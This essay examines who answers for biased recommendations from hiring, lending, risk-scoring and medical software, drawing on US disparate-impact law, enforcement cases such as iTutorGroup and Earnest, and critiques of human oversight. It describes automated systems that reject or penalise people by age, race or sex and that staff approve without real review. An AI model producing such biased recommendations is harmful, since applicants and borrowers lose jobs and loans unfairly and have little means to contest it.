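# Who is accountable when people act on biased AI recommendations

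## How a software recommendation becomes a person's decision

Many organisations use software to advise the people who make decisions about other people. A hiring program scores job applications and suggests which ones a recruiter should consider further. Other programs estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, or how urgently a patient needs care, and pass the estimate to a loan officer, a judge or a doctor. The person who receives the advice usually makes the final decision, at least officially.

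Some software recommendations are *biased*, meaning that they come from a system that disadvantages people by race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait, whether the system uses the trait itself or a proxy for it. Someone who follows one may turn down a good applicant or detain a harmless defendant without ill will and without knowing that anything is wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about who should answer for the result.

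### Who sees what

A decision based on a software recommendation involves at least three parties besides the person it affects. The *maker* is the company that builds or sells the tool, known in law as the provider, developer or vendor. The *deployer* is the organisation that adopts the tool and gives it to its users, such as an employer, bank, hospital or police force. The *user* is the person who receives a recommendation and acts on it, such as a recruiter, loan officer, doctor or judge.

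An imaginary case in The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* illustrates how little each person involved may see. A loan officer in a call centre opens an application. Her screen shows a risk score, the word "Decline" and a short explanation. She has a long queue, and internal messages remind the team to stay aligned with the model. The applicant's circumstances are unusual and she has a moment's doubt, but she clicks "decline" and reads out the system's suggested wording.

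The maker had the most control over how that score came about. Its engineers chose the records the model learned from, decided what it should predict and tested it before the sale, and they can change any of this. But they seldom see the applicant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the designers of an automated system settle in advance how it will decide but rarely see the effects of its decisions on people, which sometimes come years later.

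The bank, as deployer, chose to buy the tool. It sets the score below which staff should refuse a loan, the number of calls an officer must get through, and what happens to an officer who often disagrees with the model. It holds the records of every decision and could compare how different groups fare. But it may be unable to examine how the model works if the maker treats that as a trade secret.

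The loan officer can change one decision at a time. She sees a file and a score, but not how the score was calculated or the thousands of other files. Some US judges have been in much the same position. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica analysed the risk scores of 7,000 defendants and reported signs of racial bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, whether or not that finding was correct, the investigation also showed that judges did not fully understand how the scoring tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

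The applicant sees the least, only a refusal and perhaps a generic reason. He can complain or sue, but the bank and the software's maker have the evidence he would need.

In The Decision Lab's story, reporters later discover that the model rated certain neighbourhoods as riskier because of patterns in historical data. The bank, the staff and the maker all give accurate replies. The bank says humans made the final decisions, the staff say they followed the system, and the maker says its clients choose their own thresholds.

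The user can play an even smaller part in the decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) points out that CV-screening programs reject some applications before any recruiter looks at them. A program that only ranks applicants can have much the same effect, because it determines who appears on the first few pages of results. Many rules and company policies call for *human oversight*, which means that a person can review and overrule a system's output. But people may approve recommendations without really reviewing them, which is called *rubber-stamping*, and they tend to rely too readily on what an automated system says, which is called *automation bias*.

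### How a recommendation comes to be biased

Engineers build most of these tools by giving a program thousands of past cases and their outcomes, from which it learns which features went with good outcomes. If prejudice shaped the outcomes, the program learns the prejudice too. For example, if a company's managers spent twenty years promoting men over equally able women, a program trained on the personnel files will find that the successful employees were mostly men, and will score new applicants by how closely they resemble those employees.

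Deleting the column marked "sex" does not remove the bias, because other facts carry the same information. The name of a women's college can reveal an applicant's sex, and a career break can too, though less reliably. Where people of different races live apart, a postcode can stand in for race, so a lending model can penalise Black borrowers without containing any data on race. This can happen without the engineers intending or even noticing it, because the program uses whatever helps to predict the outcome.

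Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. Nobody can directly measure who will be a good employee or which patient is most ill, so engineers pick something they can measure. A hospital might use past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. If one group has had less access to doctors, its members will have cost less at the same level of illness, and the model will rank them as healthier than they are, even if it predicts spending perfectly. An employer runs a similar risk if it trains a tool to predict how long people stay in a job, and people from one group tend to leave sooner because their colleagues treat them badly.

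All of this happens before the user sees anything, but the maker may not be the only one who caused the bias. The skewed records may be the deployer's own, and the deployer may have asked for the target.

### Accountability, blame and liability

Being "responsible" for a biased decision can mean different things. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether or not one is at fault. *Blame* is the moral judgment that someone did wrong without an adequate excuse. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, put something right or undergo punishment, and it does not always require fault.

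A person can be accountable for a harm without being to blame for it. A head teacher, for example, may have to account to parents for an accident on a school trip that nobody could have prevented. Lima and colleagues likewise separate who is to blame for a harm from who must answer for it, legally and morally, although they add that settling the blame helps to narrow down who must answer.

Liability typically involves fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, divides the typical case into three parts: the person's act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely (through intention or negligence), and the harm was of the sort that the act made likely. In many countries, however, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if it took every reasonable care.

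Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have had enough control over what she did and known enough about what she was doing. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The encyclopedia's entry on computing lists three conditions because it splits control into having caused the outcome and having been free to act otherwise. The epistemic condition also covers what a person could reasonably have known, so ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had the means to check.

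The loan officer meets these conditions only in part. She could have clicked "approve", although her managers were tracking how closely staff followed the model. She did not know about the neighbourhoods, although she had a doubt about the file in front of her. The bank had more control and could have known more. But many people work at the bank and at the software company, and each of them may have contributed only a little. Philosophers call this the problem of *many hands*. A classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person.

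*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that deploys an AI tool or the tool's developers, though it is tempting to hold one of them responsible. Some philosophers conclude that an AI system can be involved in causing a harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame, which is called a *responsibility gap*.

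In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima and colleagues found that ordinary people placed a high degree of blame on both the makers and the users of AI systems that caused harm. The researchers deliberately let participants decide what "blame" meant, so some answers may be about accountability.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two terms from US employment law recur in arguments about biased tools. Both belong to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability.

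*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A recruiter who throws out applications from Black candidates commits it, as would an employer who told its software to score them lower. *Disparate impact* occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. It doesn't require intent, so the term fits most biased software more naturally.

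Disparate impact entered the law in 1971 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. The company required employees to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as forbidding practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

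Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into the statute in 1991. Under the U.S. Code (1964), the complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The statute's prohibitions apply to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. In hiring, the legal duty therefore falls primarily on the organisation that deploys the software, rather than on the recruiter who uses it.

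The federal government is now trying to narrow the doctrine. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its approach was unconstitutional. They argued that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. They said a disparity should create liability only where it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. This is the government's position, not a court ruling. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

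### A hiring example

Suppose an employer buys a tool to screen applicants for a job. Two hundred people apply from group A and 200 from group B. The tool recommends 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 15%, so group B's rate is half of group A's.

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC et al., 1978), US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To pass this *four-fifths rule*, the tool would have had to recommend 48 people from group B, 18 more than it did. The Guidelines allow exceptions to this rule of thumb in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The numbers here are large enough that, if the tool were equally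 likely to recommend members of either group, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

The ratio is still only evidence. For example, fewer applicants from group B might have a licence that the job really requires, and the employer could then try to justify the tool as job-related. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

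The EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the official method for justifying a test. The statute's rule on disparate impact would still apply, as the National Law Review stresses, and the arithmetic would be just as informative.

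The recruiter never sees the ratio between the two groups' recommendation rates. The tool shows her ten applications and their recommendations at a time. In a batch with five applicants from each group, it will recommend an average of 1.5 people from group A and 0.75 from group B. But in roughly four such batches out of ten, it will recommend at least as many people from group B as from group A, so she may see nothing odd.

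Her employer has all 400 results and could do the sum in a minute if it records which group each applicant belongs to, as the Guidelines advise. (The Guidelines call the employer the "user".) The maker can test its tool before selling it, but whether it sees these 400 results depends on its arrangement with the employer.

If the recruiter accepts every recommendation, the tool's ratio becomes the employer's ratio. She could reject individual recommendations, but she could hardly set out to correct a pattern she does not know about. The employer's options are also limited, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If the tool's score counts as such a test, the employer cannot lower the cut-off for group B and would have to change, replace or justify the tool.

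Suppose a well-qualified applicant from group B is rejected. There are four positions on who should answer for it. On one view, whoever made the decision must answer for it, because it is still their decision even if a machine advised them. Critics object that this blames the recruiter, as the supervising human, for things her employer and the tool's maker controlled. Others say the maker should bear some or all of the liability, because it designed the tool and was better placed to find the fault. Some philosophers hold that in some cases nobody deserves blame, because nobody had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires.

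## The view that whoever makes the decision must answer for it

People who act on bad advice usually have to answer for their actions. A manager who sacks someone on a colleague's tip still makes the decision, as does a judge who follows a probation officer's report when passing sentence. On the simplest of the four positions, a software recommendation is just another piece of advice, and whoever acts on it must answer for the decision.

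### The moral argument

Employers, lenders and landlords have the power to give or refuse a job, a loan or a home, and applicants have little say in how they decide. Defenders of this view hold that such power brings a duty to use it fairly. They argue that a decision-maker can't shed that duty by passing some of the work to a machine, any more than by passing it to an assistant.

The decision-maker also chose to rely on the tool. An employer buys screening software to save time, and the software does so whether or not it is fair. Before buying it, the employer could have asked the maker for test results or tried the software on old applications. Afterwards, the employer could have overruled recommendations or gone back to reading every application. It therefore had the control that blame requires, and if it did not know about the bias, it could often have found out.

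Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) warned in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. On this view, the lack of an explanation makes matters worse rather than excusing the employer, because an employer owes applicants a reason and should not reject anyone without one.

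Another reason for this view is what would happen if using a tool did excuse the user. Suppose an employer wants no staff over 50. If its managers reject older applicants for their age, it breaks the law. If it could avoid liability by using a program that does the same thing, it would buy one, and some company would sell it. The employer and the seller could then blame each other, and anyone could buy discrimination as a service. Even an employer with no prejudice would be safest if it never asked how its software worked.

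This argument is much more persuasive against an organisation than against the person at the screen. The bank in The Decision Lab's story could have tested the model or dropped it. The loan officer could do neither, though she owed the caller an honest answer and could have raised her doubt about his file. If "whoever makes the decision" means the person who clicks, most of the argument's premises no longer hold. Judges and doctors are a harder case because they have their own authority and a professional duty to think for themselves, and some have had to answer personally for their decisions.

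### The legal rule

US discrimination law applies this view mainly to organisations. An employer, lender or landlord is liable for using a discriminatory method to choose people, no matter who supplied it.

In its *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025), the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights told employers, landlords, lenders and others that they cannot escape liability on the grounds that another company developed the tool or that they do not understand how it works. The Division presented this as an explanation of existing law and cited federal agencies that had taken the same position. The EEOC told employers in 2022 and 2023 that they may be responsible for tools that a vendor designs or runs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using technology too complicated to understand does not excuse them from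 the rules on explaining a refusal.

The rule covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Division gives the example of a landlord who wants to rent only to immigrants because he expects them to complain less about defects. His screening tool picks people who supply an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number. Only certain immigrants can get the taxpayer number, so the landlord is selecting by national origin, which is disparate treatment even though the tool has no data on national origin. When there is no such plan, the person harmed usually has to rely on disparate impact.

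A maker may be liable as well, as a job applicant argues in *Mobley v. Workday*, but that would not release the employer.

### How a disparate impact claim works

In the hiring example, the tool recommended 60 of the 200 applicants from group A and 30 of the 200 from group B, and the recruiter accepted every recommendation. A rejected applicant from group B first complains to the EEOC, as the law requires, and then sues the employer under Title VII.

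She must first show that a particular practice caused a disparate impact. Showing that few people from group B work for the company is not enough. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of evidence in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most cannery workers were non-white and most of the other staff were white, but the Court required proof that specific hiring practices had caused the difference. Otherwise, it reasoned, many employers could protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas.

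The applicant can point to the tool and its recommendation rates of 30% and 15%. She may not need to identify which feature of the model caused the disparity, because Title VII lets a complainant treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

Her main difficulty is getting the figures, because the employer has them. She usually sees them only after she has sued and can demand the employer's records. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which apply a similar test to claims under state law, treat selection rates for men and women as evidence. She cannot prove her case merely by knowing of other women who applied and failed.

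If she succeeds, the employer must show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For Burrows, the question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The employer might run the tool on 200 of its current staff and compare their scores with their job performance. If the high scorers do clearly better, the employer has a good defence, although the comparison proves little if the managers who rated the staff were biased. An employer with only the maker's brochure will struggle, because the Uniform Guidelines expressly rule out promotional literature as evidence that a test works.

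Even if the employer proves all this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another method that would have served its needs with less impact. Suppose the model marks people down for career breaks, and a version without that feature predicts performance just as well. That version also recommends 90 people, but 49 are from group A and 41 from group B, which raises group B's rate from 50% to 84% of group A's. An employer that knew about this version and would not switch to it should lose the case.

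Changing what a tool predicts can also reduce its unequal impact. The Division describes research on the software that helps the US tax authority decide whom to audit. One version predicted how likely people were to have misreported their tax, and it recommended auditing disproportionate numbers of Black and lower-income people. A redesigned version predicted how much tax people had failed to report, and it recommended auditing more people who were richer or not Black.

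The standard the alternative must meet is disputed. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", but the Division points out that Title VII does not contain those words, and it removed them from the final version of its own rules. In New Jersey, an employer may therefore have to accept a fairer method that costs somewhat more or takes more time, though it can reject one that fails to do the job.

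If the applicant wins, a court can order the employer to stop using the tool and to pay her lost wages. Deciding who else should get money is hard. At group A's rate, the tool would have recommended 60 people from group B, 30 more than it did, but nobody can say who those 30 people would have been.

### Enforcement so far

In the best-known US case, which did not involve disparate impact, iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit brought by the EEOC. iTutorGroup is three linked companies that teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the companies had programmed their application software to reject older people automatically, and it turned away more than 200 applicants. HR Dive reported that the alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men. According to the complaint, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately,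 then reapplied about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and was offered an interview.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations. The settlement money was for the rejected applicants, according to HRD's *iTutorGroup to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC discriminatory hiring suit*, which works out at less than $1,825 each. The company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but it accepted training and other conditions in case it started again. It also agreed not to ask future applicants for their dates of birth.

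Burrows, who chaired the EEOC at the time, said, "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible." The law firm Greenberg Traurig quoted her in an article titled *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, but the alleged age limits were set by a person rather than learned from data. Setting such limits is disparate treatment, and it would have been just as illegal with paper forms. The settlement supports the view that an employer is responsible for software it set up to discriminate, but it gives little guidance on how a court would treat an employer that bought a tool without knowing it was biased.

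A Massachusetts case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company, comes closer to the usual problem. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the Attorney General's Office's allegations that Earnest had not tested its lending models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by people. According to the office, one model used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college fail to repay. An applicant with a good record could therefore do worse because other people from her college had not repaid their loans. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White ones to be penalised. It also accused Earnest of automatically refusing some people because of their immigration status and of sending inaccurate refusal notices.

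Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to the state and to stop using both the default rate and the immigration rule. It must also keep written policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the attorney general. The case rested on the state's Consumer Protection Act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the National Law Review. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the attorney general, Earnest trained its own models, and according to the EEOC, iTutorGroup programmed its own software, so neither case tested what happens when a deployer blames an outside vendor.

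Since December 15, 2025, New Jersey has required an organisation whose practice has a disparate impact and relies on a vendor's products or systems to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that those products or systems comply with the state's Law Against Discrimination. The proposed clause included an example about a hiring algorithm that the employer had not created. The state's Division on Civil Rights deleted the example but kept the principle. Its answers to common questions, published in March 2026, make employers responsible for vendor-supplied tools regardless of who developed them, according to Boudjalis (2026) in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*. The rules also explain how online application tools and facial analysis software can have a disparate impact, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025).

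The "reasonable steps" clause requires employers to check their tools, but checking does not guarantee that they will avoid liability. Under the 2025 guidance, testing counts only as relevant evidence on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Many employers in the state already have reason to check their tools. In a Rutgers University survey that the Division cites, 63% used at least one AI-enabled tool to recruit or hire, and 47% agreed that such tools might lead to unfair outcomes.

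The rules are stricter for landlords and mortgage lenders. Once a complainant has shown a disparate impact, the landlord or lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas in employment the complainant has to find one. The Division argues that housing providers are better placed than complainants to assess the alternatives, which could also be said of most deployers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

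While New Jersey was writing its rules, federal agencies were abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

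Federal regulators are also moving away from disparate impact in lending. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed removing disparate impact from those rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, had abandoned disparate impact cases by August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Less than three years earlier, the FTC had brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a facial recognition system used to identify likely shoplifters. The agency alleged that the system produced disproportionately many false alarms about women and about Black, Latino and Asian customers, and it barred Rite Aid from using the system.

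The fullest legal case for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. If courts adopted its reading of Title VII, the applicant in the hiring example would probably lose at every stage. Her initial complaint would have to set out facts showing that the tool caused the gap, before she could demand the employer's records. The employer would need to show only that the tool was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion treats aptitude tests and similar selection procedures as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Any alternative she proposed would have to match the tool in both cost and effectiveness, and the employer would win if it was reasonably debatable whether the alternative did.

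The Office's complaint about the existing system has some merit. The Office counts 34 pieces of documentation labeled essential in the Uniform Guidelines for just one type of study that an employer can use to justify a test. A small company that buys a screening tool is unlikely to produce them.

But the opinion also puts a careful employer in a difficult position. If the employer discovers the gap between the groups and switches to the version that recommends 49 and 41, it may be at risk because the Office counts even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the employer keeps the original version, it may also be at risk because the Office treats refusing an equally good alternative as grounds for suspecting intent. An employer that never tests its tool has less to explain. Bloomberg Government reported that the opinion complicates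 employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* limits it to the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) extends it to all federal agencies. Either way, people can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Office also expressly declined to address disparate-impact claims by older workers, which the Supreme Court allowed under a separate statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005).

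People who do sue may find it harder to get help or information from the EEOC. In July 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on the sex and race of staff that it has required from larger employers since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) says this could affect efforts to protect workers from discrimination. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they would not have revealed the gap in the hiring example, but they can suggest where to look. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening people by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

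State law still covers much of what federal agencies have given up. New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination applies to jobs, housing, credit, contracting and businesses open to the public, and the state's supreme court has said it will depart from federal precedent where necessary. The Massachusetts attorney general announced in 2024 that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. A few states have also passed AI-specific laws. An applicant's protection now depends more on where she lives and whether she can afford a lawyer.

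The agencies' retreat has not changed who must answer for a decision. Nothing in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion excuses an employer because a vendor wrote its software, and a company that programmed an age limit into its application form would still be breaking federal law. But federal agencies now hold decision-makers accountable for much less. Most bias that software learns involves no intent to discriminate, so it falls largely within the area where the agencies have stopped enforcing the law.

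### Is it unfair to hold someone liable without fault?

Many people find it unfair to make an employer pay for a bias it neither intended nor knew about. The usual reply is that this liability compensates victims and deters carelessness without condemning anyone. In *Lehmann v. Toys 'R' Us* (1993), New Jersey's supreme court wrote that the state's discrimination law is "not a fault- or intent-based statute". The court said that unintentional discrimination is perhaps less blameworthy but not necessarily less harmful. Federal law makes a similar distinction in the remedies it allows. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, victims of intentional discrimination can claim compensatory and punitive damages, while victims of disparate impact are limited to remedies such as back pay and court orders.

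If the employer does not bear the loss from a bad tool, the rejected applicant does, and she neither chose the tool nor gained anything from it. The employer saved money by using the tool, and it can test the tool or bargain with the maker over who pays if something goes wrong. Manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products for much the same reasons.

The liability is also less strict than the objection implies. An employer does not have to pay for every unequal result, because it can defend a method that really serves the job. It pays when it used a method it cannot justify or refused a better one. Either is a failure, though not a malicious one, to do something the employer owed to the people it was judging.

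In practice, compensation has been modest. The iTutorGroup applicants got small sums, and Earnest's $2.5 million went to the state. The claim that nobody is condemned is also a little optimistic, because most people who hear that a company has "discriminated" will also blame it.

Deterrence is the most contested part of the reply, because fear of lawsuits could lead employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Business groups warned that New Jersey's rules would put employers in the same bind. The Division disagreed, partly because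 employers can still defend practices they need.

In *Ricci*, the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair chance. This approach suits software well because a maker or an employer can try a tool on old applications before using it to reject anybody. The threat of liability gives them a reason to do so.

None of this justifies making the recruiter pay. She cannot test the tool or renegotiate the contract, and she probably could not afford to compensate 30 people. Penalising her would deter very little, because she could not have seen the pattern.

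## The view that the supervising human takes the blame for what others control

People may still blame the recruiter, because her name is on the rejections and the employer's records show that a person reviewed each recommendation and agreed with it. Critics of human oversight think this is common and usually unfair. In their view, organisations assign a person to supervise a machine, give her little power over it and then blame her for its failures.

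### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a person who works with an automated system can take most of the moral and legal blame when it fails, despite having limited control over what it does. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest human.

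Elish drew the idea from two accidents. In March 1979, workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of water. The automatic safety systems started up, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the operators had acted on wrong information, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blockage.

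In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane stalled and fell into the sea about four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators cited several causes, including poor training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

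Elish accepts that the crews made serious mistakes, but objects that they kept all of the responsibility after computers had taken over much of the control. US aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. Elish considers a moral crumple zone to be more than a scapegoat because the rules assign responsibility to the human before anyone has investigated.

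Her paper is about whom the public considers at fault, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable, although she expects public perceptions to influence official inquiries. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) partly supports her, because people in its experiments shifted responsibility from the AI to the human, even when they were the human themselves.

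### From emergencies to routine approval

A recruiter working through a ranked list is in a very different position from a pilot in a stalling plane. The pilot has to take over suddenly after hours of watching and do something difficult that he has rarely practised, which research on automation has found people are bad at. The recruiter hears no alarm, her screens all look much the same, and no single rejection looks like an accident. She could in principle stop and think, so a lack of time is a weaker excuse for her, unless someone else has limited her time.

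Elish's own counterexample also suggests caution. The press did not blame the technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Similarly, a recruiter can't see the pattern of bias in a hiring tool, and the pattern usually takes a long time to emerge. She may therefore be less likely than a pilot to be blamed in the news. But the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended, whereas a biased tool usually does, and this makes it easier to look for the fault in the person using it.

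Recruiters are at more risk from the records of their decisions than from press coverage. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, points out that the record shows that a human approved the recommendation, but not whether approving it was the only practical option. She calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where the nurse who checks a chatbot's advice takes the blame for missing a drug recommendation that could harm the patient.

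If the recruiter in the hiring example has one eight-hour day for all 400 applications, she has 72 seconds for each. If a careful reading takes six minutes, she would need 40 hours. By setting that deadline, her employer has in effect decided that she won't read most of them carefully. This makes the case against the organisation stronger than it is in many emergencies, which can start with something nobody chose, like the ice on the Air France sensors.

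In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that staff under this kind of pressure are rational to go along with the machine, because they lose more than they gain by questioning it. He calls the resulting review "procedural theater".

### Ben Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes entirely alone, as the EU's main data protection law does. Another 14 emphasise that staff must be free to depart from the software's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, to rule out token reviews.

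Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An organisation can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Even staff with real discretion often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. None of the policies gives a standard for "meaningful" involvement, and explaining the software's output, a popular aid, can make people trust wrong answers more. More recently, Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* described a CV-screening experiment in which people could not adequately spot and correct an AI's racial bias.

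Agencies usually buy a prediction tool because they think it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction you didn't make, especially one that comes without clear reasons, is harder than making your own.

Green's second claim follows from his first. If human review doesn't work, requiring it does harm, because it reassures people that a faulty tool is safe to use. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew that the scores could be wrong or biased and relied on judges' discretion to correct for this. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a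 score that changes no sentences can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges at all.

Requiring human review also helps the people in charge avoid accountability. Austria's public employment service promoted its tool for deciding what help to give job seekers as objective and precise. When the tool was criticized, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that staff would check. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees the officers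 could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use.

Green argues that better reviewers would not solve the whole problem. He thinks some tools are unjust even when accurate, for instance because they extend police surveillance, and that a good reviewer would only make them look more respectable. He wants agencies to justify a tool publicly before they adopt it.

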